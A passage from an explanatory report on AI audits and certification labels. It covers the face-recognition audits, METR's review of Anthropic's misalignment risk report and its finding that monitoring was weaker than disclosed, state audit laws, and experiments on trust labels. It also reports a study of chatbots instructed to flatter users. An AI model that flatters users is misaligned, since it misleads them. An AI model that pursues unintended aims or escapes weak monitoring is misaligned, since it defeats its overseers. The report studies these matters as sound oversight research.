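| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 test | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
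| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions, and their errors fell most for the group that had had the highest error rates. Their overall error rates also fell, so the companies had not simply moved errors from one group to another. The two companies outside the first audit did worse than all three.

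The comparison suggests that being named made a difference but doesn't prove it. Raji and Buolamwini did not pick the named companies at random, and they had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those two may also have improved. Microsoft and IBM may already have been planning better versions. Because the companies knew which kind of photograph the researchers used, some of the improvement might not carry over to other pictures.

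The audit also changed mainly what it measured. Making face analysis software more accurate does little to satisfy someone who objects to police using it. In June 2020, IBM left the general facial recognition business and Amazon suspended police use of its software, but they did so during nationwide protests against police violence, so it is hard to know how much the audits contributed.

### METR's review of Anthropic

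By 2026 evaluators had begun to publish reviews of frontier developers' safety claims. In October METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR had access to some non-public evidence, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from its published report.

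METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because METR thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

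Someone who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. METR's conclusion is like an inspector's finding that a building is unlikely to burn down because it contains almost nothing flammable, but that its smoke alarms might not work. The tenants would be safe until someone moved in furniture. Similarly, METR's agreement gives little reassurance about the more capable models that Anthropic is in business to build.

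The review also shows the value of access to unpublished material, because an auditor who read only the published report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. But METR could not publish the examples that changed its mind, so readers have to trust its description of them.

An audit like the one Illinois requires might not have reached METR's conclusions. METR examined whether Anthropic's evidence supported its claim, while an Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a developer followed its framework and the Act's disclosure rules. A developer can comply by faithfully using a method that would miss a dangerous model, if its framework specifies that method. However, METR cannot fine Anthropic or make it improve its monitoring, and no law required Anthropic to respond.

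### Why some findings changed more than others

The audit of face software had no legal backing, yet the software improved quickly afterwards, while New York City's law has produced few published audits. One likely reason is that Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to audit, whereas New York's employers can often decide that they don't need an audit. The researchers also published comparable figures for competing products, so customers could see which companies did worse. New York's employers publish their reports on separate websites, if at all.

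Whether an audit leads to change also depends on whether the company can dispute what the finding means. Northpointe could answer ProPublica with a different measure of fairness, and courts kept using COMPAS. No company could defend misclassifying a third of darker-skinned women. Microsoft and IBM also had a commercial reason to correct the fault, because they could do so without making their products worse for anyone else. A vendor whose hiring tool favours men may have to give up some accuracy, or some customers, to change it.

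Publicity doesn't reliably make companies change, even when the figures are clear. When Raji and Buolamwini published their results for Amazon, the company disputed their method. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the plants that the regulator was prepared to shut down. METR's criticisms of Anthropic don't reduce to a number that customers can compare, and METR can't penalize Anthropic for ignoring them.

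In Illinois, audit findings will be published and an official will be able to sue, so the state should be a better test of compulsory audits than New York City. A long run of favourable reports could mean that developers had become more careful, or that they had written frameworks that were easier to comply with. Researchers could tell which by comparing the new frameworks with those published earlier under California's SB 53 and counting the specific promises that developers had dropped.

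## Does people's trust follow the results of audits?

From 2028, developers covered by the Illinois law will have to publish their audit reports, but few people will read them. Most people are more likely to see a certification label, a mark showing that a system has passed some assessment. In experiments, labels have raised trust a lot, a little or not at all. Even a large rise would not show that the trust is well founded, because people might trust a bad system just as much if it had a label.

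### What people say about labels

Most people say they want labels when researchers ask. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. 81 per cent said they would prefer an AI system with a label, while 6 per cent preferred one without. 71 per cent said they would be more likely to accept a decision from a labelled system. But respondents didn't have to give anything up for the label, so a recruiter might answer the same way and still buy an unlabelled tool that cost half as much.

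The survey used the Digital Trust Label, an existing mark developed by a Swiss non-profit foundation. To earn it, a company must pass an audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about the label. Eleven said the security criteria matched what they expected from the name, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction", the part closest to fairness. Several noticed that the label did not cover how often a system gives the right answer, and some worried that it could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55 per cent agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

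Each survey participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated both again as if the systems had earned it.

| Average rating | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
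| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

All four ratings rose. They rose more for high-stakes uses, but the ratings for those uses started lower and had more room to rise. People still trusted labelled systems with high-stakes decisions less than unlabelled systems with low-stakes ones.

This design probably exaggerates the effect of a label. Participants rated the same system twice, and only the label was new the second time, so many could have guessed what the researchers expected. The study also had no comparison group that rated the system twice without seeing a label.

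### Experiments in which labels raised trust

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing only some participants the label, a mark for trustworthy AI with an explanation of what it meant. All participants imagined applying to a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview, then rated the system on seven-point scales.

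The same label raised belief in the system's competence by 0.95 points in the first study, which had 128 participants, and by 2.06 points in the second, which had 232. This difference is odd because both studies recruited mostly young people in Germany through social media. The third study is the best guide because its 846 participants were broadly representative of the UK population. They rated the system's competence at 5.1 with the label and 4.3 without it, and their intention to use it at 4.0 with the label and 3.4 without it.

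The researchers also tested a longer label that listed the seven requirements from the European guidelines but gave no results for any of them. It increased participants' trust, raising their belief in the system's competence by 0.55 points more than the short label did.

Labels also made people more likely to agree with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being." In the third study, the score for this kind of trust was 4.7 with a label and 3.8 without. An audit can't show that a company's software cares about applicants, though it might show that the company treats them well.

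Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, de Almeida and colleagues found no sign that the stakes changed the label's effect. Labels worked about as well for music recommendations as for job applications, even though participants clearly saw that the two differed in importance.

A label on one system also lowered trust in an unlabelled one. In the third study, everyone rated two systems. People who saw one labelled and one unlabelled system rated the unlabelled one's competence at 3.9, compared with 4.2 among people who saw only unlabelled systems. This effect would be useful if auditors labelled every good system and no bad ones, because people would trust the bad ones less. But a small vendor with a good hiring tool might be unable to afford an audit, and people would then trust its tool less for no good reason.

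### Experiments in which they did not

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, found almost no effect. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and choosing how much of it to invest through an online adviser. (The abstract gives €10,000, but the experiment and the reported investments use €100,000.) One group got an AI adviser with no assurance. A second got an AI adviser certified by the TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars. A third got a formally verified AI adviser, with certain behaviour guaranteed by a mathematical proof, and a fourth got a certified human.

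Formal verification covers every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. For example, a proof could establish that the adviser will never recommend a risky portfolio to anyone who says they want to avoid risk. Such a proof is therefore much stronger evidence than a certificate showing that the developer followed good procedures, though it doesn't guarantee a profit.

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
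|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust was slightly lower with assurance than without it, but the differences in both trust and investments among the three AI advisers were small enough to be due to chance. Tausch and colleagues note that the median investment was higher with the verified adviser and suggest that assurance might affect behaviour without people noticing. The evidence for this is weak, because a rough calculation from the spread of the answers puts the true effect of verification on the average investment anywhere from a fall of about €3,000 to a rise of about €12,000.

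Assurance made people feel they understood the adviser better. On a five-point scale, their confidence that they knew how it worked and what its limits were rose from 2.95 with no assurance to 3.30 with verification. Some of that confidence may have been misplaced, because the researchers did not explain the mathematics in any detail.

The investment's outcome affected trust far more. At the end, half of the participants learned that their investment had gained 10 per cent a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. At those rates, €60,000 would have become about €97,000 in the first case and €52,000 in the second. Average trust differed between the two halves by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large gap for this kind of study.

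Tausch and colleagues consider this a problem, because luck and market conditions affect returns, while a proof is direct evidence about the adviser's quality. But their participants read whether the adviser's strategy had succeeded or failed, as well as whether the market had risen or fallen, so they had some reason to change their minds, although perhaps not by so much.

The results also show why a trust rating is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. People who trusted their adviser more invested more, but trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in the amounts. Even these investments were hypothetical, and someone risking €100,000 of real savings might read a certificate more carefully. Tausch and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 71 per cent of investors who had used such AI advisers called certification very important when choosing one. People apparently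 give certification more weight when asked about it directly than when they have other things to consider.

An earlier experiment, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), also found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, though trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants understood seals for verification the least but wanted verification the most.

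### Why the results disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between these results. In the third study by de Almeida and colleagues, the label raised belief in the system's competence by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In the data from Tausch and colleagues, if certification raised trust at all, it probably did so by no more than about an eighth of a standard deviation.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes some researchers' theory of a "trust tipping point", in which labels help most when a system seems moderately trustworthy and help little when it already seems very good or very bad. But unlabelled systems scored near the middle of the scale in both experiments, so the theory gives no reason to expect such different results, though this comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ.

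The issuers' familiarity doesn't explain the disagreement either. The investment adviser's certificate came from the TÜV, which is well known in Germany, whereas de Almeida and colleagues described MyJob's issuer only as a foundation that specialised in assessing AI. If familiarity were decisive, the certified adviser should have gained more trust than MyJob.

The wording is a more likely cause. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had checked whether the system met criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues told theirs that the TÜV had checked standards and processes, but added that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". This statement accurately describes what such a certificate covers, and it gives people a good reason not to trust the adviser more.

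People sometimes think a seal covers more than its issuer intended. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for online shops that covered business practices and security. Consumers who saw the seal also expected better products. If people make the same mistake about AI labels, some of the extra trust in the positive experiments may come from misunderstanding, and clearly stating an audit's limits would remove that part of the trust.

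The comparison groups may also explain some of the effect. In their third study, de Almeida and colleagues told everyone that some AI systems had earned a label, and told those rating an unlabelled system that it had not received one. This may have lowered trust in unlabelled systems as well as raising it in labelled ones. But it can't fully explain the effect, because the first two studies also found large effects when the comparison group just saw no label.

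Finally, participants in the investment study had more to consider, because they went through a simulated interview with the adviser and saw a proposed portfolio before deciding. The MyJob participants read a short description, so the label was a large share of what they knew. Researchers could test these explanations by adding the TÜV disclaimer to the MyJob label or giving MyJob participants more information about the system.

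### The effect of the word "trustworthy"

Part of a label's effect could come from the word "trustworthy" itself, even if no audit supports it. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". The participants then read descriptions of AI that helps drivers plan routes, park and steer. The two groups' descriptions differed only in the word used, "trustworthy" or "reliable", and its variants.

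Participants who read "trustworthy" were more likely to agree that such technology cares about people's well-being, but they were no more willing to use it. They also expected it to be easier to learn, though that result was barely statistically significant. The researchers tested eight such questions, so there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one false positive if the word had no effect. The result about caring is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

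This may be because participants were repeating the definition they had just read rather than reacting to the word. According to that definition, which comes from the guidelines, trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms and/or conceptualize moral principles".

The study also bears on Freiman's worry that calling AI trustworthy will lead people to blame the machine instead of its makers. The two groups gave almost the same answers when asked how much the AI was to blame and how accountable it was when things went wrong, which is mildly reassuring about the word "trustworthy". But both groups rated the AI's blame at about 3.5 out of 5 on average, so people seem quite ready to blame software whatever it is called.

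### Warnings that change opinions

If auditors found that a chatbot flattered its users, a regulator might require a warning. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such warnings with 2,610 people. Each person discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Earlier research had found that such flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict.

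Participants saw one of three banners above the chat, or none. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect. The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Both explicit warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. People also considered it less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did not reliably change how right people thought they had been, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

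Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection, but their results show a less sharp contrast. The explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance but is not far below the smallest effects on trust. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a result as evidence of no meaningful effect only if it ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The result for the strongest warning met that test for willingness to make amends, but not for people's belief that they were in the right.

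The study therefore shows that any effect on the advice's influence is small, but it doesn't rule one out. This still suggests that a warning is a poor substitute for fixing the product. A recruiter could likewise read that a hiring tool undervalues older applicants, agree that it is a poor tool, and still be more impressed by the people it ranks highest.

### Telling good systems from bad

The experiments with MyJob, the investment adviser and the driving aids used imaginary systems, so they couldn't show whether labels help people tell good systems from bad. Ibrahim and colleagues used a real chatbot, but everyone got the same one, so their experiment couldn't show this either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of research on AI that explains its outputs. They say researchers often use overall trust ratings to judge whether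 people trust a system appropriately, without evidence of how well the system performs.

In one study, 644 people used either a reliable or an unreliable AI system, with or without a certificate, to identify bacterial infestations. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the research by the company OwnYourAI, people trusted the system more before using it if it had a certificate (an average of 3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. After they had used it, the system's reliability had the strongest influence on trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect.

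People felt more let down by a certified system that performed badly than by an equally bad uncertified one, and this lowered their trust. The certificate also had a benefit, because people using an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often when it was certified. But using such a system well also requires rejecting its wrong advice, which could be harder if a certificate makes people less vigilant.

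Participants corrected their first impression because they could see how the system performed. In hiring, people get much less of this feedback, since recruiters never see how rejected applicants would have performed and applicants see only their own results. This makes them more dependent on audits and less able to tell from experience when an audit is misleading.

In a second experiment, *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues let people choose from a small market of AI systems, some good and some "lemons", an economist's term for poor products that buyers can't recognise in advance. In each round, participants either made a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or picked one of ten AI systems to make it for them. The researchers varied how many of the ten were lemons and how much information participants got.

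People who had no information about individual systems used AI too little when few systems were lemons and too much when many were. They learned a little over the rounds, but not enough to correct this. This suggests a risk in Knowles and Richards's idea that the public could trust or distrust AI as a whole, because even if regulators removed most bad systems, people might not adjust their trust by the right amount.

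Other participants saw each system's accuracy but not its data-quality score, which indicated how well it would cope with new cases. This partial information helped them avoid lemons, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. They used and trusted AI about as much as before but chose better systems, which is what a good audit report should achieve. The benefit shrank when most of the systems were lemons.

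With complete information (both scores), participants avoided the low-quality systems but still handed only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. Their results were around 20 per cent worse than if they had always used those systems. Some people may dislike giving up control or taking a risk, which an audit report won't change.

An accuracy score, however, shows how good a system is, whereas a label shows only that it passed, so lenient auditing makes a label less useful. Suppose a label adds 0.79 points to people's belief in a system's competence, as in the third MyJob study, and people respond in the same way whoever awarded it. If 95 per cent of sound hiring tools earn the label, the average extra trust would be:

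| Unsound tools that get the label | Extra trust in sound tools | Extra trust in unsound tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

An experiment that measured only how much trust rose after people saw the label would give the same result for all three rows. In the first row, the label would raise trust in bad tools almost as much as in good ones.

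People could protect themselves by responding more strongly to labels from strict auditors, but none of these experiments compared labels from strict and lenient auditors. Wischnewski and colleagues found that trust depends on the issuer, which is encouraging if people trust issuers for being strict and not just for being familiar. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people about a proposed AI label modelled on energy labels for appliances, and one called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".
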